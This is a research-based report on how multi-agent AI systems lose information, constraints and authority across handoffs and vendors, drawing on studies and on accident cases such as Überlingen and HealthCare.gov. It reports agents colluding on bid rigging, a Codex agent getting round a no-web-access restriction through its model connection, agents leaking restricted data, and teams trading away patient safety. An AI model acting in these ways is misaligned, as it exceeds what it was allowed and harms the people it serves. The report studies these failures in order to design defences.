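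The missing rechecks also don't depend on mixing vendors, since the researchers found them with every harness, model and scenario they studied. The study reports which failures occur but not how often they occur in each configuration, so it doesn't show whether mixing vendors makes missing rechecks more or less frequent. Each model also ran only in a harness that suited it, such as Anthropic's models in Claude Code, so the effects of the model and the harness are hard to separate. Analysis agents did most of the tagging, and people validated as much of it as they could. The researchers accept that the tagging may have missed other failures, and it could also have missed rare cases where an agent did recheck a claim.

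When researchers encouraged buyers' agents in the vehicle market to coordinate their bids against the seller, whether the agents colluded depended on their vendor. In one run with all three vendors, the Codex and Cursor buyers colluded, while the two Claude buyers refused and one of them called the plan bid rigging. The pattern was the same whichever agent was selling. No buyers colluded without the encouragement.

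The other case was a World Cup run in which no agent was supposed to have web access. The restriction failed because the Codex agent, which needed a connection to OpenAI's servers to run its model, used that connection to request a web search. The Cursor agent in the same team could reach only Cursor's own addresses. The team got full marks for the outcome.

### How errors add up over four handoffs

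Let p be the chance of an error at each handoff, c the share of errors that a check catches, and n the number of handoffs. The chance that a run contains at least one uncaught error is

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

If a workflow has four handoffs, each with a 5% error rate, and no agent checks what it receives, 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of runs contain an uncaught error. If checks catch 60% of errors, 2% of handoffs pass on an error, and the share of affected runs falls to 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) models delegation chains similarly but assumes that checks catch half of the errors. At that rate, 9.6% of runs in the four-handoff example would contain an uncaught error.

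The formula assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent, that each check is equally likely to catch any error, and that somebody corrects the errors a check finds. The last assumption was false for the tent purchase, where a check found an error and nobody corrected it.

The estimate that 18.5% of unchecked runs would be affected assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent. The share would be 5% if all the errors fell in the same runs and 20% if no two errors fell in the same run, so the estimate is already close to the maximum. Independence between handoffs matters much less than whether the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

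The formula also assumes that an error stays the same once it has occurred, but a false or doubtful claim can change as agents pass it on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through chains of five agents, choosing claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent had to write a "verified summary" for the next but received nothing to verify it with.

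When one model filled all five positions in the chain, 63% of the final summaries kept the meaning of the original claim, compared with 31% when the models came from five different developers. In the mixed chain, 59% of the separate statements in the final summaries had no support in the original claim, compared with 31% in the single-model chains.

The mixed chain always used the same order, which weakens this evidence against mixing vendors. Most of the damage came at the fourth position, where Mistral 7B cut the share of unchanged claims from 79% to 42%, so one weak model could explain much of the difference. All five models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger agents may do better.

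Cao and Dou got a clearer result by attaching provenance to each claim, including its source and whether any evidence supported it. In the single-model chains, 97% of claims then kept their meaning to the end. The record stopped most agents from embellishing claims, though the claims could still be false.

### Whether a checker from another vendor helps

The 60% catch rate depends partly on how much the checker's blind spots overlap with those of the agent it checks. Using a second vendor's model as the checker seems to reduce this overlap but not eliminate it.

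Reid and colleagues take their 60% figure from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a vendor added only about two percentage points to the first rate and seven to the second, after controlling for the models' accuracy and, on the second leaderboard, other features such as architecture. When both models were wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies.

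That last finding is a problem for companies that pair the best models from two vendors. But the figures come from multiple-choice tests, where every model can choose the same plausible wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a narrower field. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models make the same yes-or-no mistake:

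shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. Across 15 open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Those figures come from a simple classifier that read each model's verdict from its internal activations.

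The formula can replace the fixed catch rate in the handoff example. Suppose the sending agent is wrong in 5% of handoffs, and a checker judging the same items would also be wrong 5% of the time. An error gets through only when both are wrong on the same item.

| Correlation of errors | Errors caught | Runs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 95% | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 70% | 5.8% |
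| 0.36 (same family) | 61% | 7.6% |

Using a checker from a different model family reduces the affected runs from 7.6% to 5.8%, which is a worthwhile gain, but if the errors were independent, only 1.0% of runs would be affected. These figures are illustrative, because Gorbett and colleagues measured the error correlations in models that were wrong about 20% of the time, and the correlations may differ in more accurate models.

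In the paper's data, pairing models from different families made almost no difference to shared errors. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With a second type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. At such high error rates, two models are often wrong together by chance alone, so reducing the correlation helps less. A more accurate checker would reduce both terms of the formula.

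Adding several vendors' models and letting them vote runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Its accuracy was 72.0%, and its best single member reached 71.8%. The test deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the human majority as correct, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings.

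Even a perfect method for choosing between answers fails when every answer is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. Stronger models would raise that limit, but adding another vendor's model would raise it only if the new model solved a problem that all the others missed.

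### Where a second vendor does help

Results are better when the checker has worked solutions or code to examine. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and check solutions. They measured how much more accurate the answers a checker accepted were than the solver's answers overall. Models gained most from checkers in a different family and least from checking themselves. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking other families' work. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most.

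Lu and colleagues counted two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models as separate families, so their families don't correspond exactly to vendors. Still, their result supports using different model families when one agent checks another's work, which is the situation that matters most here. *EULER* (2026), a multi-agent system for mathematical discovery, also did better with a mix of models. With the same total budget, it solved an average of 12.8 problems when different models shared the work of proposing, criticising and verifying ideas, compared with 11.1 when one model did all three.

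In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

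In their data, among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same coding agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Using different agents therefore reduced the overlap only slightly.

Even so, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Voting mainly removed mistakes that one program made alone. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio. But at the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting can't remove an error that most of the trio share.

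*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ways of reviewing code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 found 64 errors, while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing vendors, because two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 versus 82 on the items where all the reviews succeeded).

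The scoring may also have favoured it. A program matched the reviews partly by keywords in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English. In single reviews, Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 on the tutorials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third vendor, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work, so a company may gain nothing by adding a weak checker from another vendor.

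These studies support using a strong checker from another vendor, but not assuming that its errors are independent of those made by the agent it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that a different vendor name is weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring how correlated the agents' errors are, and repeating the measurement after each model update. For the pump purchase, that would mean testing the checker on errors the supplier's agent has actually made, so the manufacturer would need records of them.

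Having a different model check a claim also doesn't make up for missing evidence. In one World Cup run, a Codex agent told a Claude agent that it couldn't reach the web. The Claude agent had also failed to reach it, and treated the two failures as independent confirmation that nobody had access. It was right that time, but the same reasoning would have misled it if the Codex agent had overlooked a working tool. Similarly, a checker that sees only the message "200 pumps in stock" can't find the error without the warehouse record, whichever vendor built it.

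## Limits, identity and authority lost when a task is handed over

Agents pass on instructions as well as claims, and instructions come with conditions. Suppose that on Monday a buyer at the manufacturer tells the orchestrator to order 200 pumps for delivery by Friday. The total, including freight, must not exceed €50,000, finance must approve before any payment, and the authorisation expires at noon on Wednesday. In this version of the purchase, the supplier arranges the freight, so the task goes through three handoffs.

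| Handoff | What the message contains | What falls away |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to sales agent, Monday | An order for 200 pumps by Friday, with a note that finance knows about it | The price cap, and the rule that finance must approve first |
| Sales agent to freight agent, Tuesday | A delivery address, a date and a request to bill the customer | The buyer's identity, and whether the buyer agreed to a separate freight bill |
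| Freight agent to payment agent, Thursday | An invoice for €2,100 on a confirmed order | The date on which the authorisation lapsed |

If the payment agent pays, it spends money that finance never approved, a day after the authorisation ran out, even though every message was true. The orchestrator had a good reason to leave out the price cap, because a supplier that knows a customer's limit can quote right up to it. But the orchestrator then has to enforce the cap itself and tell the payment agent about it separately. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* uses the term *scope distortion* for cases where a delegated task drops, changes or broadens a limit.

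### Why summaries keep facts and lose constraints

When a handover message leaves out a limit, such as a price cap on pumps, the receiving agent can still place the order and has no sign that a cap existed. A missing fact is easier to notice because it often stops the work. A freight agent without a delivery address, for example, can't book a lorry, so it has to ask.

A handover can also keep a constraint's topic but lose the requirement itself. "Finance must approve before payment" and "finance approval is outstanding" both mention the approval, but only the first forbids paying without it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Yiheng Sun, Huifei Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such a constraint into four parts: the order to stop, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. A summary that mentions only the unmet condition looks complete but omits the other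 three parts.

The researchers tested this on synthetic office tasks. A reviewing agent correctly identified a blocker, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executing agent that saw the handoff but not the underlying policy chose what to do. When the handoff carried the blocker unchanged, no executing agent took a forbidden action. A light summary weakened the blocker in 25% of 48 runs but led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened it in all 48 runs, and the executing agent took the forbidden action in 54% of them. The rate of forbidden actions matters more than the rate of weakening, because the researchers also counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff only left out a detail such as who could approve.

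Restoring all four parts to a set of damaged handoffs cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. In a related test, restoring only the order to stop had the same effect, while restoring only the unmet condition left the rate at 73%. The set-up partly guaranteed these results, because the executing agents had instructions to obey explicit blockers and treat caveats as advice.

Telling the executing agent to check for authorisation before acting also worked, cutting forbidden actions to under 2% even though the handoffs were still damaged. The manufacturer can't change how the supplier's agent writes messages, but it can make its own payment agent check for finance's approval before every payment.

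### What a receiving agent must know

When the freight agent's invoice arrives, the payment agent has to work out whether the manufacturer sanctioned the payment or another agent invented it. The freight agent's identity doesn't settle this, because a correctly identified agent can still ask for something nobody authorised. The payment agent needs to know:

- who originally gave the authority, with evidence that no agent along the way could have forged;
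- who is making the request, and how the authority reached them;
- which action, amount and recipient the authority covers, and which approvals must come first;
- whether the authority is still in force, or has lapsed, been withdrawn or already been used.

The authority must also never grow as agents pass it on. If Scope₀ is the set of actions the buyer permitted and Scopeᵢ is the set permitted after handoff i, the condition is

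Scope₃ ⊆ Scope₂ ⊆ Scope₁ ⊆ Scope₀

The last agent is then allowed to do only what the buyer permitted. But separate bills can still add up to more than the limit. In the earlier €600 overspend, the pump and freight bills were each within the limit, so some agent or program also has to keep a running total.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested how well signatures protect such a chain. Their prototype used A2A for a medical reimbursement that went from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its own request, and a separate protected record carried the original authorisation. The checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including forged senders, altered amounts and reused authorisations. The one that succeeded added a permission to those the patient's agent had delegated to the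 hospital's agent. The check on the delegation path confirmed that the right participants appeared in the right order, but not whether permissions had been added along the way. Donno and colleagues tested that check in isolation, so the result does not show that an outsider could get past the whole system this way.

In another experiment, the hospital's agent was set up to act dishonestly. It changed the maximum reimbursement from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the protection on the record and signed a new request with its own genuine key. The request passed the signature, authorisation and delegation-path checks. It passed because the agents that created and checked the record shared one secret key, so any of them could produce a valid record. If only the original principal had been able to sign the limits, and everyone else could only verify the signature, the hospital's agent could not have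 changed the amount unnoticed.

### Confused deputies

A *confused deputy* is a program with more rights than its caller, which the caller induces to use those rights on the caller's behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user with no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's rights.

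The payment agent could make the same mistake. It can move the manufacturer's money, which the freight agent can't do. If it checks only that it has the right to pay €2,100, it will pay. It should check whether the manufacturer authorised this payment to this haulier. An unauthorised payment could happen even if the freight agent isn't malicious.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can't open the relevant personnel, finance or security records, so it delegates to a specialist agent that can. The employee is entitled only to public information and asks for nothing else, but in 70 of 90 runs the answer included restricted information.

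The specialists could ask who the employee was and what the employee was allowed to see, but none did. In six runs they used the channel to ask business questions, after they had already opened the record. The replies included the employee's identity and permissions, but the specialists didn't apply them. Of the 30 personnel answers, 21 disclosed performance ratings but none disclosed pay, which the specialists seemed to judge too sensitive to share. What the employee may see depends on the company's rules, so an agent that goes by how sensitive information seems will protect some of it by luck.

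Ma and colleagues deliberately made this workflow vulnerable. They left the employee's permissions out of the delegated request and instructed the specialist to trust the assistant and answer fully. The 78% rate therefore does not estimate how often real companies leak data. When the researchers attached the employee's verified permissions to the request, none of 20 new runs leaked restricted information, although they tested this with only one model.

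### Rules that agents lose inside one company

The leak occurred in one of five tests in EAIR, which included 1,158 runs in total. The runs used ten models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each test had a company rule that no single step was guaranteed to enforce.

| Operation | Rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated payments | Credits to one customer total at most $40 a quarter | 47 of 60 |
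| Approval of a report | The official cause of an outage follows the evidence, whoever reported it | 24 of 120 when a powerful vice-president blamed a supplier |
| Handoffs and records | An email to a customer states correctly whether a discount has approval | 38 of 150 |
| Delegation | An employee receives only permitted information | 70 of 90 |
| Routing | A contract goes to the reviewer who can read the company's policies | 149 of 240 |

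When an intern made the same false claim about the outage, only 2 of 120 runs ended with the supplier blamed. The reviewer opened fewer records when the claim came from the vice-president, who controlled its staffing and performance rating. In the routing test, the orchestrator chose a reviewer based on how each candidate described its own abilities, and often preferred a confident generalist to the legal agent.

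The discount test shows how a handover can produce a record of an approval that nobody gave. In a meeting, a finance manager leaned towards an 18% discount. Only a pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had asked the committee. Of the first summaries, 94% left out that this was one manager's tentative view, but only 2% misstated the decision and none misstated the scope of the request. The next agent had to enter the request in a customer database with four possible statuses, none of which fitted a personal opinion without a decision, and 29% of these records misstated the decision. When a later agent had to reconcile two conflicting records, it chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 cases and never flagged the conflict.

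Adding database fields for the approver didn't help. Afterward, 12 of 30 final emails were wrong, compared with 9 of 30 before, a difference that could be due to chance. When agents were required to query the approver, they got a reply in almost every run, but 7 of 30 emails were still wrong because agents didn't always correct what they had already written. The discount test was also the only one in which the original failure persisted after repair, in 3 of 20 runs.

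In each run, one model filled all the roles under test, so these failures don't depend on mixing vendors. No model was safest on all five tests, so a company couldn't avoid the failures by choosing the right vendor. EAIR tested no models from Anthropic or Google. It also did not compare single-model teams with mixed ones, so it can't show whether a vendor boundary makes the losses worse. But a vendor boundary would make some repairs harder. One company can attach an employee's permissions to every internal request, but when a request goes to another company, that company must also agree to read and enforce them.

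### Reports from working systems

Eon, a cloud data company, ran into an identity problem when it moved parts of its assistant, Buzz, behind A2A. Rachel Neriya Schifter describes the work in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026). Buzz sends questions to specialist agents. About twenty of them run in the same service, but others had to run separately, such as one with production credentials that Buzz shouldn't hold. Customers may also connect their own agents, built on frameworks that Eon doesn't run.

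One of the separate agents answers questions about a customer's business data, where the meaning of a term like "active customer" can depend on the user's team or region. Without the user's identity, this remote agent would answer as a generic service account, with the wrong definitions and possibly the wrong permissions. A2A had no dedicated place for this identity, so Eon's engineers wrote it into the identifier that links messages in a conversation. The remote agent extracts the user's identity from there and reads the data with that user's access rights.

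The answers also arrived without enough information about where they came from. If a user shares the answer that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague can't check the number without knowing which data and definitions produced it. Eon wrote an A2A extension that sends this context with the text. But there is no public registry where another company's agent could look up what the extension means, so that company's developers would have to add support by hand.

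Three more problems reached users in production, and Schifter concludes that A2A added failure modes rather than removing any. Eon would choose it again, mainly because agent cards let customers add agents without new code from Eon. This is one company's account. The identity fix worked because Eon owned both ends of the connection, and a customer's own agent would not recognize the user's name in the conversation identifier.

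Bug reports give a broader but less detailed picture. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and found 944 about multi-agent problems. Of these 944, 62 were about coordination and handoffs, 42 about context that agents lost from shared memory, 36 about agents with inconsistent views of shared state, and 12 about malformed messages. These four groups make up 16% of the 944, though not every handoff problem involved lost information.

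The individual reports describe losses like those in the pump purchase. In one project, agents kept using the placeholder domain example.com instead of the one the user had specified, because the setting never reached the agent's tools from its memory. In another, switching on streaming made a team of agents lose the user's files, and a wrong user ID led agents to return other people's data.

These counts are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how often handoffs fail. They probably understate silent losses, since a developer who never notices that a spending limit has disappeared won't report it. Most of the projects are frameworks in which one developer assembles the whole team of agents, so the bugs can occur without a vendor boundary.

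### Authenticated delegation

Several proposals would attach verifiable authority to the request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a credential that lets an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has permitted. The credential extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a user, for example, connect a calendar app to an account. In the paper's example of an agent buying a flight, the user could put a card number and a budget in the agent's prompt, but keeping to the budget would then depend on the model's reliability. With a credential, the booking service can store the card securely and enforce the limit itself.

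Agents now often impersonate their users, so a service can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. Such a token could restore the buyer's identity in the pump purchase. OAuth's token exchange can also record a longer chain of agents, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't narrow authority at each step.

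*DelegateGuard* (2026) adds the narrowing. When an agent delegates, the new grant may not broaden the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations or the destinations in the old one. Each grant also has a depth, the number of further delegations it allows, which must fall every time:

depth(new grant) < depth(old grant)

An agent with a depth of zero can't delegate, so the chain ends there. The orchestrator could then let the sales agent arrange transport without giving it the right to bill the manufacturer.

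Expiry must be checked at the moment of use. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a verifier rechecks the whole chain each time, including every signature and limit and whether any link has been revoked, without relying on earlier results. For payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). The protocol proposed in that paper also reserves money against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before an agent can pay, which would stop an agent from paying both of the two bills that together exceed €50,000.

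These mechanisms would have prevented every loss in the three handoffs if the credential had included the buyer's conditions and the payment agent had enforced them. A credential doesn't help if the receiving agent's vendor doesn't support it. The designs are also new, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that they share the principles of preserving the chain and narrowing authority at each step, but treats this as a shared intuition among a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

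### When the credential is valid and the request is wrong

Suppose the buyer wanted pumps for a 400-volt supply, but the orchestrator's summary left out the voltage. The sales agent offers 230-volt pumps within the price limit, and the orchestrator accepts. The credential covers 200 pumps from this supplier for up to €50,000, so every check passes and the manufacturer gets pumps it can't use. A credential shows only that a request is within its written limits, which may leave out much of what the buyer wants.

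*Agent-ZTA* (2026) notes that a credential may also stay valid after a security problem elsewhere in the chain has made the action it authorises inappropriate. If an attacker takes over the supplier's agent on Tuesday, an authorisation that lasts until Wednesday still looks valid unless someone revokes it.

A combination of steps can be forbidden even when each step is permitted. In an example from *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), an analyst asks for a summary of the liabilities that could affect a company's value. One agent retrieves the documents it is allowed to read, which exclude a restricted memo about a further liability, and another agent writes the summary. Nobody has opened a forbidden file, but the summary must be presented to the analyst as partial, because presenting it as complete would mislead the person deciding what the company is worth.

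Writing more of the principal's intention into the credential would catch some of these errors, including the wrong voltage. South and colleagues propose translating permissions from ordinary language into precise access rules that people can audit. If a language model does the translating, it can drop a condition just as a summary can, and every later agent would then enforce the incomplete rules.

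## Gaps and overlaps in who must act

An agent can have full authority to act and still do nothing because it expects another agent to act. Accident researchers describe two faults that arise when several controllers, human or automatic, control the same process. In a *gap*, each controller assumes that another will act, so none does. In an *overlap*, two controllers act and their actions conflict. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* takes this distinction from Jacques Leplat, who studied industrial accidents. In one of Leplat's examples, a signal between a steelworks' blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

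Suppose the haulier's lorry breaks down on Thursday morning, and the freight agent reports that the 200 pumps will arrive on Monday instead of Friday. Someone must cancel the order by 5 p.m. and find other pumps. The orchestrator could cancel and buy from a rival supplier. The sales agent could cancel and pass the order to a partner firm near the factory.

| | Sales agent waits | Sales agent cancels and uses the partner firm |
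|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator waits** | Gap: the pumps arrive on Monday, and the manufacturer has to pay for them | 200 pumps arrive on Friday |
| **Orchestrator cancels and uses the rival** | 200 pumps arrive on Friday | Overlap: 400 pumps arrive on Friday |

Both agents can have good reasons to wait. The orchestrator may expect a supplier to cancel an order it can't fulfil, while the sales agent may treat cancellation as the customer's decision. In the overlap, either agent's action alone would have solved the problem.

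Making the agents more willing to act exchanges one fault for the other. If each acts with probability q, without knowing what the other will do, the chance that exactly one acts is

2q(1 − q)

If two agents each act independently with probability q, the chance that exactly one acts is never more than 50%. At q = 0.5, there is a 25% chance of a gap, where neither acts, and a 25% chance of an overlap, where both do. At q = 0.9, the chance of a gap falls to 1%, but the chance of an overlap rises to 81%. To do better, the agents need a rule for which one acts, or must agree on it in time.

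### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the last minute before the collision.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and an air traffic controller in Zurich was directing them. Both carried TCAS, an on-board system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft have TCAS, the units tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

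| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend; TCAS tells it to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and it does |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
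| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was issuing a climb command. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know that TCAS had issued commands, thought the conflict was solved and turned to another aircraft.

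The rules did not make clear which instruction the crew should follow. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid for when crews had no contact with controllers. BFU found that the rules issued by ICAO (the international aviation body), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

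The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Having both crews follow the same rule might have mattered more than whether that rule favoured TCAS or the controller. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it.

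The investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They also wanted TCAS to send its instructions to controllers automatically.

Mixing vendors did not cause the conflict. The two TCAS units came from the same manufacturer, neither showed signs of a malfunction, and their instructions were compatible. The BFU report also lists as causes that the controller's instruction came late and that the Swiss air navigation company had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

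### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, had a gap in responsibility that lasted for years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to *Federal Marketplace*, a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. CGI Federal built the core of the system, which checked whether people qualified and enrolled them. QSSI built the account system and a hub for checking applicants' data against government records.

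A project with this many suppliers needs a systems integrator, a company or team responsible for making the parts work together. CMS did not plan for one before the launch on 1 October 2013. According to the full review, as reported in FedScoop's *HHS IG finds a slew of inadequacies in Healthcare.gov acquisition*, CMS considered CGI Federal to be the integrator, but CGI Federal did not consider itself the integrator. According to the watchdog's later case study, *HealthCare.gov*, which draws on interviews with 86 officials, staff and contractors, CMS's technical leaders instead thought CMS itself was the integrator. In both accounts, nobody was coordinating all 33 companies.

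CMS staff also disagreed about who led the project inside the agency. When asked afterwards, they named four different divisions, and several named positions that had been vacant. In late 2011 the White House's chief information officer recommended appointing a chief executive for the project. CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer in early 2013, in addition to the existing job. It never formally announced the appointment.

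Warnings therefore had no clear recipient. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. One consulting firm's reports went only to technical staff, while another's recommendations went only to senior officials, including the head of CMS.

Responsibilities on the project also overlapped. The CMS staff who monitored the technical work and those who managed the contracts gave contractors inconsistent answers. During 2012, staff with no authority to change CGI Federal's contract added numerous tasks to it. The responsible contracting officer did not know about these tasks until a newly assigned colleague found the overrun.

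On launch day, the site began to fail within two hours. It had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times the expected number, and only six people applied and chose a plan. The first bottleneck was QSSI's account system. QSSI had underestimated the capacity the system needed because it didn't know that every visitor would have to use it. The teams were also slow to find faults because each contractor could monitor only its own system.

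CMS named QSSI as the integrator later that month, as The Washington Times (2015) also reported. CMS and contractor staff then worked as one "badgeless" team, regardless of employer, and postponed less important features. While QSSI repaired the account system, CMS had CGI Federal build a replacement in case the repair failed. This duplication was useful because CMS had ordered both and could choose between them. The site could handle heavy use within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period.

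The integrator's contribution to the recovery is unclear because CMS also changed its staffing, working methods and contracts at around the same time. Late policy decisions and poor technical choices contributed to the failure, but the HHS Office of Inspector General considered the lack of clear leadership the most important cause. CMS needed an integrator because 33 companies were involved, but the confusion between its own divisions could have occurred with a single contractor.

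### How agents create the same faults

Similar gaps can arise in the pump purchase. Suppose the manufacturer adds a reviewing agent, which objects to paying for pumps that will arrive late. The orchestrator treats the objection as advice and lets the payment proceed. The reviewer does nothing more because its only task was to report the problem. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes a case in which a "block" message failed to stop the action. The manufacturer has to decide beforehand whether an objection stops a payment and who can lift the objection. It can program its own payment agent to obey the reviewer, but it can't make the supplier's agent do the same.

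An agent can also act before the others have answered. At 3 p.m. the orchestrator asks the sales agent whether Friday is still possible. By 4 p.m. it has no reply, so it confirms the order. The sales agent is still checking and expects the orchestrator to wait. The orchestrator has treated silence as consent, although the two agents never agreed on what silence would mean. The orchestrator could avoid this by stating in its question how long it will wait and what it will do if it gets no reply.

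Requiring a person's approval doesn't help if each side assumes the other has asked for it. Here, the manufacturer's buyer must approve a delivery delay from Friday to Monday. The sales agent assumes that the orchestrator has consulted the buyer, because both belong to the manufacturer. The orchestrator assumes that the supplier's sales staff have called the buyer, as they usually do about delays. Both agents record the new date as accepted, and the buyer learns of the delay when no pumps arrive on Friday. A receiving agent could catch the missing approval by requiring a record of the buyer's decision.

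### Experiments on diffusion of responsibility

*Diffusion of responsibility* has a formal and a behavioural meaning. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses it when two agents are responsible for the same outcome. For example, if two factories pollute a river and the fish die only because both did, each is responsible because it could have saved the fish by not polluting. Psychologists use the term when people who would help if alone leave it to others in a group.

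*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents show the behavioural kind. The researchers gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

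In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so no program could meet both targets. The researchers wanted to see whether teams gave up more safety than a single agent would.

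They did with the three strongest models. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team.

| Model | One agent | Team with a group chat | Team with a safety lead | Team with a safety lead and a safety document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 | +36 |
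| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 | +19 |
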